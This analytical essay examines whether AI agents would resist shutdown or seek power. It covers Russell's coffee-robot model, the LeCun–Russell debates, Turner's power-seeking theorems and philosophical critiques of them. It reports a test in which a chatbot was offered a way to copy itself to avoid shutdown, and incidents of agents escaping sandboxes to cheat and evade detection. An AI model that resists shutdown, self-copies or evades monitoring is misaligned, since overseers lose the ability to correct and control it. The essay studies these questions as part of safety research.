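| Cost of disabling, *c* | Expected reward if it disables the switch | Expected reward if it leaves the switch alone | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
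| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | Disable |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | Disable |
| 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.99 | Disable |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Leave alone |

Russell's own version matches the top row, except that the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing it has no downside for the robot, so any chance of being shut down is enough to justify doing so.

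### The 2019 exchange

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a long argument followed in the comments, which are transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described his coffee MDP and wrote that the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation". The replies from LeCun and Zador each change something in the model.

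LeCun first said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. That is true in the model, because no reward follows delivery, but the robot still has an incentive to protect itself before delivery. His point also depends on the job being short. Suppose the robot delivers one coffee a day for 100 days, with a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody switches it off for good. It can expect to make about 63 deliveries if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables it. It would now give up as many as 37 coffees to disable the switch, compared with a hundredth of a coffee when it had only one to deliver.

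His main reply was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which he compared to building a car without brakes. A safeguard term is a penalty *h* for disabling the switch, so the robot resists only when *p* > *c* + *h*, and a penalty of 1 removes the incentive in the one-delivery model. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. The number of caveats matters in the model because the relevant *c* is the smallest loss of reward from any way of avoiding shutdown. A heavy penalty for touching the switch therefore achieves little if the robot can lock the kitchen door and lose only 0.001.

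LeCun also wanted people to be able to add new terms to the objective when they notice bad behaviour, which drops the assumption that the reward is fixed. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly replies that people control the goals of properly designed systems from outside. But if a correction would stop the robot fetching coffee, a robot that judges everything by its present reward has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown. The inequality stays the same, with the chance of correction in place of *p*. Correctable objectives therefore help only if the robot has no reason or no means to block the correction.

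The two men then argued over a real case, Facebook. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this supported his argument, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The case partly supports each of them. Capable engineers deployed a bad objective, so the mistake doesn't require stupidity. They could also replace it, because the software had no way to stop them.

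Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, because they might retaliate. LeCun had already made the related point that any machine can be physically attacked. Let *q* be the probability that resistance itself gets the robot stopped before it delivers. Disabling the switch then earns 1 − *q* − *c*, and the robot resists only when *p* > *c* + *q*. With *p* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.001, a 1 per cent risk of retaliation is enough to deter it. Russell replied sarcastically that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the killer robot to choosing 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a solution but not a natural one.

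This objection is good against the violent version of the story but weaker against the general point. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell noted that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Quiet resistance is also less likely to provoke retaliation, so it has a lower *q*.

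LeCun's final safeguard was a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first. He said it would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If so, *q* would be 1 and resistance would be pointless, but he gave no evidence for this rule. Russell found the proposal terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was moderating the discussion, took him to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority over machines only. A narrower job may be easier to specify, but the designers could still specify it wrongly.

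Bengio thought they might disagree partly because LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing misalignment and Russell would not. LeCun instead suggested they all agreed that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, and so people must be able to correct it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change.

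Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the thread appeared, later reviewed it and found it very confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but thought LeCun and Zador made some good points. He thought they should have fixed an environment and debated how likely it was, given their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, that seeking power would be optimal or that a system would learn to seek it. That would have been a better debate, because Russell had proved something about one objective in one environment, while LeCun was talking about the objectives and environments he expected engineers to choose.

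### What the model proves and what it assumes

The model shows that a robot can resist being switched off without a survival instinct, a wish to dominate or any emotion. A machine with no evolutionary history can therefore still have a reason to resist, contrary to what Zador and LeCun's article infers.

The argument proves that a robot would resist being switched off if it has a fixed objective, an easy way to resist and no competing values. It also assumes that the robot finds the best plan and acts on any advantage, however small. LeCun denied the last assumption when he said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. At *p* = 0.01, the robot gains at most one hundredth of a coffee by resisting. A perfect optimiser would resist even for that, but a system that had merely learned to fetch coffee well might never consider the switch.

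*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a test in which researchers supplied these assumptions. They instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, telling it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email which said that the company no longer wanted that goal and was shutting the chatbot down, and which spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The instruction provided a fixed objective and ruled out competing values, and the email provided an easy way to escape. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". The researchers tested how a model behaves under Russell's assumptions, so the result can't show how often they hold.

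The blog post *Fetch The Coffee!* strengthens LeCun's reply by distinguishing a simple coffee machine on wheels from a general assistant that has to work out what a request means. The simple machine may scald someone's ankle, but its designers have decided in advance everything it can do. The assistant has to infer whose coffee to fetch, how much, and whether a picture of a cup would do. If it can get all of that right without specific instructions, it would be strange for it to count a delivery that kills someone as a success. General competence might therefore provide some safeguards without designers having to add them.

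One commenter replied that this confuses understanding a request with caring about it. A system whose real objective is some measure of satisfied requests could fetch coffee perfectly while secretly breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy. The reply is right that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. But it assumes that the assistant has a separate objective behind its helpful behaviour, and the coffee example gives no reason to believe that.

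### From useful to pursued

The step from goal realization to goal pursuit can also fail because getting something useful may not be worth the effort. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time that he values more than the money, and it might fail. He thinks that saying an AI "will be incentivised" to get something blurs the two claims, so that support for the claim that it would be useful to the AI is mistaken for support for the claim that the AI will pursue it.

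The price puts Gallow off, whereas scruples keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. In the coffee model, both count as drawbacks of resisting, but greater intelligence affects them differently. A more intelligent robot can disable its off switch faster and with less risk, but it won't necessarily care less about the person who wanted to use the switch.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that it would seek them anyway. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks is assuming something about the agent's desires, and supporters of the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that. His answer is right about scruples. It is less convincing about delay and the risk of failure, because these matter to any robot that wants to deliver coffee soon, and greater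 ability does reduce them.

He also describes a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only keep the person waiting. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine with almost any goal would need more resources, but it doesn't count against Russell's claim. If the milk robot could disable its off switch in one second, and being shut down would end the errand, it would have the same reason to do so as the coffee robot.

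*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim that power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney argues that a case for catastrophe also needs premises about how hard it is to train power-seeking out of an agent before release, and how dangerous a superhuman agent that values power would be. The coffee model doesn't support either of these premises.

### What it is to promote a goal

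Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

The obvious baseline, doing nothing, fails in some cases. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the post only if he does nothing. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Using the chance of success before the action as the baseline fails too. Artie, now seeking tenure, has a 95 per cent chance if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes now and then, and almost none if he never publishes. Since he will probably publish regularly, his overall chance is about 91 per cent.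 Publishing now and then would lower that chance, so on this account it would count against his goal, even though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to judge whether an action promotes a goal by comparing it with a particular alternative. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons for action work the same way. Almost whatever a man named Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but this matters only if those are his only options.

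The argument about resources depends on what the alternative to extreme resources is. Having them rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. It would be dangerous for an agent to acquire extreme resources when it could acquire moderate ones, but Sharadin says that many goals give no reason to do so. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

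The gum example has a weakness, because a million dollars could pay somebody to open the shop if it were closed. An agent that cared only about gum would take even that tiny gain if it came free. Sharadin has a better reply when he discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources may always be useful. He distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the alternatives.

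Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand, counting one more does this, but acquiring energy doesn't. Buying a ticket wouldn't promote the goal of being in New York either, so the view seems too narrow to cover ordinary means to an end. He notes that its supporters usually add something about probability, which brings back the comparison between actions.

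His objection is much stronger against resource-gathering than against resistance to shutdown. In the coffee model, the robot can disable the switch or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is an ordinary option and the one people would want it to choose. Disabling the switch raises the chance of delivery from 99 to 100 per cent. This gives the robot a real but weak reason to resist, which a small drawback or a mild moral reservation would outweigh.

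### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun and Bengio disagreed again in February 2026, this time about whether AI systems should have goals at all. According to LeCun's post, reproduced in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio called at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi for systems that make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He wanted AI that can only fulfil the goals people give it, within guardrails it must obey.

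Bengio's position had changed more. In 2019 he called it reasonable to think that people would learn to handle misaligned values, and he expected that very capable machines were some way off. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that ChatGPT had changed his mind. His new proposal, Scientist AI, trains a system to estimate which statements are true. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without any preference among outcomes. Without such preferences, the system would have no reason to protect its off switch.

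In 2019 LeCun spoke of safeguards as terms in the objective, which a large enough reward could outweigh. He later told TIME that designers should hard-wire the guardrails so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks them. He still trusted designers to choose good objectives, but this safeguard is stricter. In the coffee model, it removes the robot's option of disabling the switch instead of penalizing the robot for doing so.

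He had also come to call large language models intrinsically unsafe, because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. This weakens his 2019 argument from evolution, because a machine that never evolved can still pick up something like a survival instinct by imitating creatures that did. Bengio gives imitation as one source of self-preserving behaviour in current models. His explanation differs from Russell's, since an imitator might resist shutdown even when doing so doesn't help with its task.

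By April 2026 Bengio and LeCun were closer than the February exchange suggests. Bengio told Wiblin that he could have presented his idea better, and that he was now extending the predictor into an agent. The agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal includes a working off switch, disabling the switch scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. Both men now want agents that pursue goals within limits. LeCun would build the limits into the system's design, while Bengio would rely on an honest predictor to assess whether an action is safe. Either approach must be able to recognise that locking the kitchen door amounts to disabling the switch. Bengio believes he can prove safety guarantees for his design, but in April he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

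Bengio and LeCun still disagree about how worried to be. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection. Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun a few weeks later for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. In the coffee model, a tighter sandbox raises *c*. Tightening it is worthwhile on either man's view, but a leaky sandbox doesn't explain why an agent given an ordinary task would try to get out.

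## Theorems about reward-maximising agents

Russell's coffee model covers one objective in one small environment. Alexander Turner wanted a result that covered many objectives. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues kept the environment fixed, varied the rewards, and asked which actions would be best for most of them. They published the final version in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on the paper.

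### One outcome against two

Suppose a robot can either let somebody switch it off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in the kitchen or in the garden. Nobody knows the robot's reward function, so each of the three final outcomes gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six equally likely ways to assign them to the outcomes.

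| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is better in four of the six cases, or two-thirds. Only the ranking matters, so any three different numbers give the same result. If staying on leads to a choice of *n* rooms, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the *n* + 1 outcomes, so staying on is better with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 90 per cent for nine rooms and 99.9 per cent for 999.

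Shutdown is no worse than any other outcome in this calculation. With nine rooms, being off and being in the kitchen are each the best outcome 10 per cent of the time. Staying on is usually better because it keeps nine outcomes available, while switching off leaves only one.

### Value and power

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and actions, and in which the agent always knows its current state. They leave the rewards blank at first. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once a reward function *R* gives each state a number, the value of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

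V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about what comes next, while one with γ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the next step. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

They define the power of a state as the value an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions:

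POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy for *R*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the current reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts a total into a reward per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the robot's rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. A robot that is off receives the same reward *r* at every step, worth 10*r* in total. Subtracting the current reward leaves 9*r*, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives *r*, which averages 1/2. A robot in the hall will next enter the kitchen or the garden for good, whichever has the larger reward, and receive that reward at every later step. The same arithmetic gives the larger reward, which averages 2/3. The hall therefore has more power than the off state.

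This definition covers much of what people mean by power. For example, an agent has more power if it has money and less if it is handcuffed. But the definition concerns only how well placed an agent is to get what it might want, and doesn't mention control over other people.

### What "most" means

The two-in-three result assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed, which isn't true of real goals. Turner and colleagues avoid this assumption. They take any reward function, swap its rewards between states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make each action the better one. An action is better for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, its count is at least as high as the alternative's. The six rows of the table are the six versions of a single function, and staying on is better in four of them and worse in two.

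The proof also uses swaps. If being off is best in a row, exchanging the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" gives a new row in which the kitchen is best, so the agent does better by staying on. Different rows remain different after the exchange, so staying on is best in at least as many rows as switching off. The argument works whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because the definition allows a tie. When one side has strictly more options, it wins outright for at least some starting functions. The definition also counts every version of a reward function equally, although, according to a footnote, people might be more likely to specify some versions than others.

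Two of their results compare options in this way. The options at a state are the set of paths the agent could follow from it, with a record of how often and how soon each path visits each state. In the first result, if the paths from one state include a copy of the paths from another, after swapping some states, the first state has at least as much power for most distributions of rewards. The second result applies when two actions lead to regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. If one region's paths include a copy of the other's, the action leading to the larger region is optimal at least as often, for most distributions.

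Shutdown loses such comparisons because a robot that is off stays off, which leaves it only one path. Both results hold at every discount rate, but the paths have to match step for step, and according to the paper, few environments have such exact symmetry. The main theorem therefore concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the states where it ends up matter. Roughly, if one set of places to settle contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. So when the agent has several places to settle, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. A robot can leave the kitchen after settling there, but it cannot leave shutdown, so an agent that would rather end up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

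They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player's character. If the rules stay the same but other reward functions replace the scoring, most of those functions favour dodging the nearest ghost, even though most don't resemble the original score.

If the agent in the coffee model maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, a one-time cost averages out to nothing. The cost *c* of disabling the off switch therefore can't deter it, however large *c* is, provided that some other final state is even slightly better than being off. A robot that has to finish a job by lunchtime isn't maximising a long-run average, so the result doesn't apply to it. The paper leaves open how closely the choices of an agent with γ just below 1 would follow this result.

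### What the authors proved and what they conjectured

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that this often means avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower others. They also caution that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power, because trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe the full state of the world.

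Even by the paper's own definition of power, more power is not always worth having. In one example with random rewards, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most rewards. This counts against inferring that most goals favour fetching resources just because resources bring power.

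The theorem also has a reassuring implication. The paper suggests that an agent moving through a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it removes options. The agent would tend to avoid other irreversible damage for the same reason that it would tend to avoid shutdown, so the result isn't specific to dangerous behaviour. Whether keeping options open is dangerous depends on whose options the agent would have to remove to do so.

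They are more careful about the burden of argument than many people who use their work. They say that people with no information about a reward function should expect it to favour power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold. They add that people do have information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, though designers may find it hard to specify ones that avoid harmful power-seeking. The theorem therefore supports a default expectation only for somebody who knows nothing about how the system came to have its goals.

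### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. They require only that people can redirect the agent by changing its settings, such as its reward function. Suppose that for every setting that makes an agent choose shutdown, there are *n* rearranged settings that make it stay on, with no overlap between the sets of rearrangements. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown. In any family of rearranged settings, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of them favour staying on or are neutral. For the simple robot, *n* is 2.

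The result covers agents that minimise their reward, agents that are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options, and satisficers, which settle for anything good enough. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always stays on in the two rows of the table where being off is worth 0. In the other four, being off and one of the rooms are both good enough, so it picks each half the time. Across all six rows, it accepts shutdown one time in three, exactly as often as the maximiser does, so satisficing gives no protection in this model.

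A robot that ignores its rewards and picks a final state at random also stays on two times in three, and Turner and Tadepalli's definitions count it as tending to seek power. This makes the theorem very general, but it also means the result requires very little "seeking". An agent can be more likely to end up in the larger set of outcomes just because that set is larger, whether or not the agent wants anything.

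Turner and Tadepalli's argument about capability is more informative. They discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard for AI because points are rare. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions based on the final screen favour leaving. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not find its way out under any of the reward functions they considered, so switching between them could not redirect it to the other rooms, but it could redirect an algorithm that explored better. They speculate that as training methods improve, developers will be able to steer agents towards more outcomes, including ones that require gaining power.

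That seems plausible, but people's ability to direct an agent anywhere doesn't determine where they will direct it. A taxi can go to any address in a city, and counting the addresses is a poor way to predict where it will go tonight. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world, and that they are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or people can't redirect it in the relevant way.

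### A model with resources in it

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had published a different model in 2015, which deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls it the Regional Allocation Model. It divides the universe into regions and adds up the agent's utility for each one. At each step the agent decides how many resources to use in each region, and using them may yield more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind draining a region whose state it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if it can gain more utility by using the resources elsewhere.

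Suppose people live in region A, which holds 100 units of energy, and taking the energy would ruin the region. The agent makes paperclips in region B, where they are all it values, and each takes one unit of energy. The agent takes all the energy from A if it is indifferent to what happens there, but leaves the energy alone if it values an intact A as much as 101 paperclips.

This result comes closer to the feared scenario than anything Turner and colleagues proved, because one agent's gain can ruin another. It assumes that the agent is indifferent to the place where people live, or at least cares less about it than about what the energy would let the agent achieve. Thorstad argues that such a result concerns how an agent trades one value against another, and that instrumental convergence contributes little to it. The remaining dispute is over why anyone should expect an AI system to be so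 indifferent.

### Thorstad's three challenges

In the 2026 version of his paper, Thorstad concentrates on the theorem of Turner and colleagues and raises three objections, which he calls premise shifting, threat durability and motivational inertness.

Thorstad uses "premise shifting" to mean that the theorem supports the wrong step of the argument. Critics of the AI scenario often suggest that people could simply switch off a system that tried to disempower them. A result about avoiding shutdown helps to answer these critics, but it gives no reason to think that the system would try to disempower anyone. Power in the theorem's sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Keeping options open also doesn't clearly require getting rid of people. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

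The objection is right about catastrophic goal pursuit, and the paper already labels the step to taking resources a conjecture. But Thorstad describes the shutdown claim too narrowly, as a claim about agents whose goals would disempower humanity. The theorem covers most reward functions, including harmless ones, and a system that people can't switch off is already out of control in one important respect, even if its goal is harmless. However, the theorem doesn't establish this loss of control, because its model treats shutdown as a state the agent can decline to enter and includes no people who try to enforce it.

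Thorstad makes the point about durability with an invented environment called Dreamland. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters, it can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. For example, if the agent can settle in any of nine rooms outside or 91 places in Dreamland, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the best outcome is in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time.

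Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives developers an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and would treat Dreamland as a single outcome, but then they give up the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive.

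Dreamland is a correct application of the theorem, not a refutation, but it undermines the use of the theorem to forecast behaviour. The count treats outcomes as interchangeable, so any reward is as likely to land on one as on another. If an agent values all 91 dream states equally, it has in effect one outcome there and nine outside, and the odds return to nine to one in favour of staying out. Engineers couldn't use Dreamland as a remedy either, because a robot that wants to deliver coffee can't do so there, however many states it contains.

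Defenders can reply that goals are usually about things like how many proofs or paperclips exist, and that the outcomes available to a running machine differ in these respects while the dream states do not. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

The objection from motivational inertness is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent system wouldn't need anything close to perfect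 moral learning or training data to conclude that being switched off is better than disempowering humanity.

A small calculation supports his point about the count. Suppose that training has a 95 per cent chance of giving a robot a reward function that makes it accept shutdown, and otherwise gives it random rewards. If the robot can choose between shutdown and nine rooms, it avoids shutdown in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent of cases. With 999 rooms, the figure is about 5 per cent. If training succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 72 and about 80 per cent. The risk therefore depends much more on the reliability of training than on the number of options.

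Thorstad's example works because he knows that he had a decent upbringing. He assumes that something similar will be true of advanced AI, but he hasn't established it. In the 2024 version he complained that the theorems are neutral about designers, when people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. That complaint applies equally to optimistic forecasts. On the other side of the debate, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems by counting only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training.

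### Turner's later view

Turner has come to agree with much of this criticism. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which presents the early results. He still thought the post beautiful, but called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, training in which a system's actions earn rewards.

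The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, the reward is a signal that a training algorithm uses to adjust a network, and the trained network need not pursue the reward or anything close to it. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned of this in a footnote to the 2022 paper. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee might learn a habit of walking to the kitchen, and swapping rewards between states reveals little about what such a robot would do if somebody tried to switch it off.

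Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the mistaken picture of reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them. He disputed the argument that, because more deceptive systems than honest ones would score well, training will probably produce deceptive systems. The same logic, he argued, implies that networks should always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because most functions that fit the training examples do fail on new ones. Yet trained networks often succeed on new examples.

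Turner has not said that the proofs are wrong. He thinks better of the 2022 paper, which he considers informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a choice will lead to, and more likely to apply to realistic agents. So it would be inaccurate to say that he has either shown or disproved that trained AI systems will seek power. In the 2024 essay he says that he isn't arguing that alignment is easy.

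One danger he still takes seriously is that people will turn models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. Such an agent might care about outcomes in the way the theorems assume. But its instructions would come from a person, not from a random swap of rewards, and anyone could examine them directly to see whether they favoured resisting shutdown, as Russell did with the instruction to fetch coffee.

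## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner's theorems describe agents that collect rewards as they move between states. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney assume only that an agent is instrumentally rational, meaning that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility by its own standards. Each asks which of the agent's choices people could predict without knowing what it wants.

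### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He treats a possible world as a complete history of everything and gives each world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. He draws these numbers at random under three conditions: they all have the same expected value; each is as likely to be a given distance above that value as below it; and they are independent, so knowing how much Sia wants one world doesn't help predict how much it wants another.

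He bases this on the orthogonality thesis. If we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, and nobody designs those goals with care, we should treat Sia's desires as a random draw. He grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

An option counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than someone picking at random would be. With four options the threshold is 25 per cent, so an option can be convergent even if Sia will probably choose something else.

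When Sia has only two options and no later choices, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the options are, so there is no instrumental convergence. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each as likely to fall above the average as below it, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Biases appear only when Sia has more than two options or has later choices to make.

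One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose that one option leads to a certain world, while each of two others leads to one of two worlds on a coin toss. All five worlds are different, and their values come from the same bell curve. The value of a coin toss is the average of two worlds' values, so it tends to be closer to the middle, while the certain option is more likely to be very good or very bad. Sia therefore chooses the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. Sia is also most likely to rank the certain option last.

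Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it can pick whichever of two outcomes it now values more, whereas changing them leads to a single outcome. If the values Sia now gives the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three, the same share as for staying on in Turner and colleagues' simplest case. Gallow expects this bias to carry over to many decisions but not all. For example, if Sia wants only to press a certain button, and pressing it changes what Sia wants, then Sia can't achieve its goal without letting its desires change.

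Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In their view, dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has that goal. Gallow's result withstands this objection only if a rational agent must judge a change of desires by the desires it has before the change, as an agent that maximises expected utility does.

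The last bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers Sia a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the best, so there is a four in five chance that Sia waits on the first day. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, or plan around what it predicts it will want at each later stage. Gallow finds the bias on both views, although its size may differ.

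### Survival, resources and catastrophe

Gallow confirms only one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources. Sia may even be less likely to improve its cognition than if it chose at random, because it can't foresee what it would choose with an improved mind, so the improvement leaves more to chance.

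A bias towards later choices does not imply a bias towards survival, even though a destroyed agent makes no choices. His counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, up to a limit of nine pulls. This gives ten plans, from stopping at once to pulling nine times, and nine of them begin with a pull. If Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it risks its life 90 per cent of the time.

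The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on treating each plan as leading to different worlds with unrelated values. It counts "alive after two pulls" and "alive after three" as unrelated outcomes, much as the count in Thorstad's Dreamland treats different ways of counting sheep. If Sia's desires were random but concerned only whether it ended up alive or dead, half the possible Sias would take the safe option and half would pull the trigger. The example does show that a preference for having later choices isn't a preference for survival.

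Gallow gives several reasons why the three biases at best weakly support expecting catastrophe. A future without people might leave less to chance, but a plan to remove them might leave more, because its success would depend on how they responded. A future without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions. The bias towards keeping its desires could lead Sia to resist people who wanted to change them, but people might also help Sia satisfy those desires. Finally, an outcome can be more likely than a random choice would make it and still be unlikely. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

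His target is the claim that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome", not the weaker claim that it is a plausible one.

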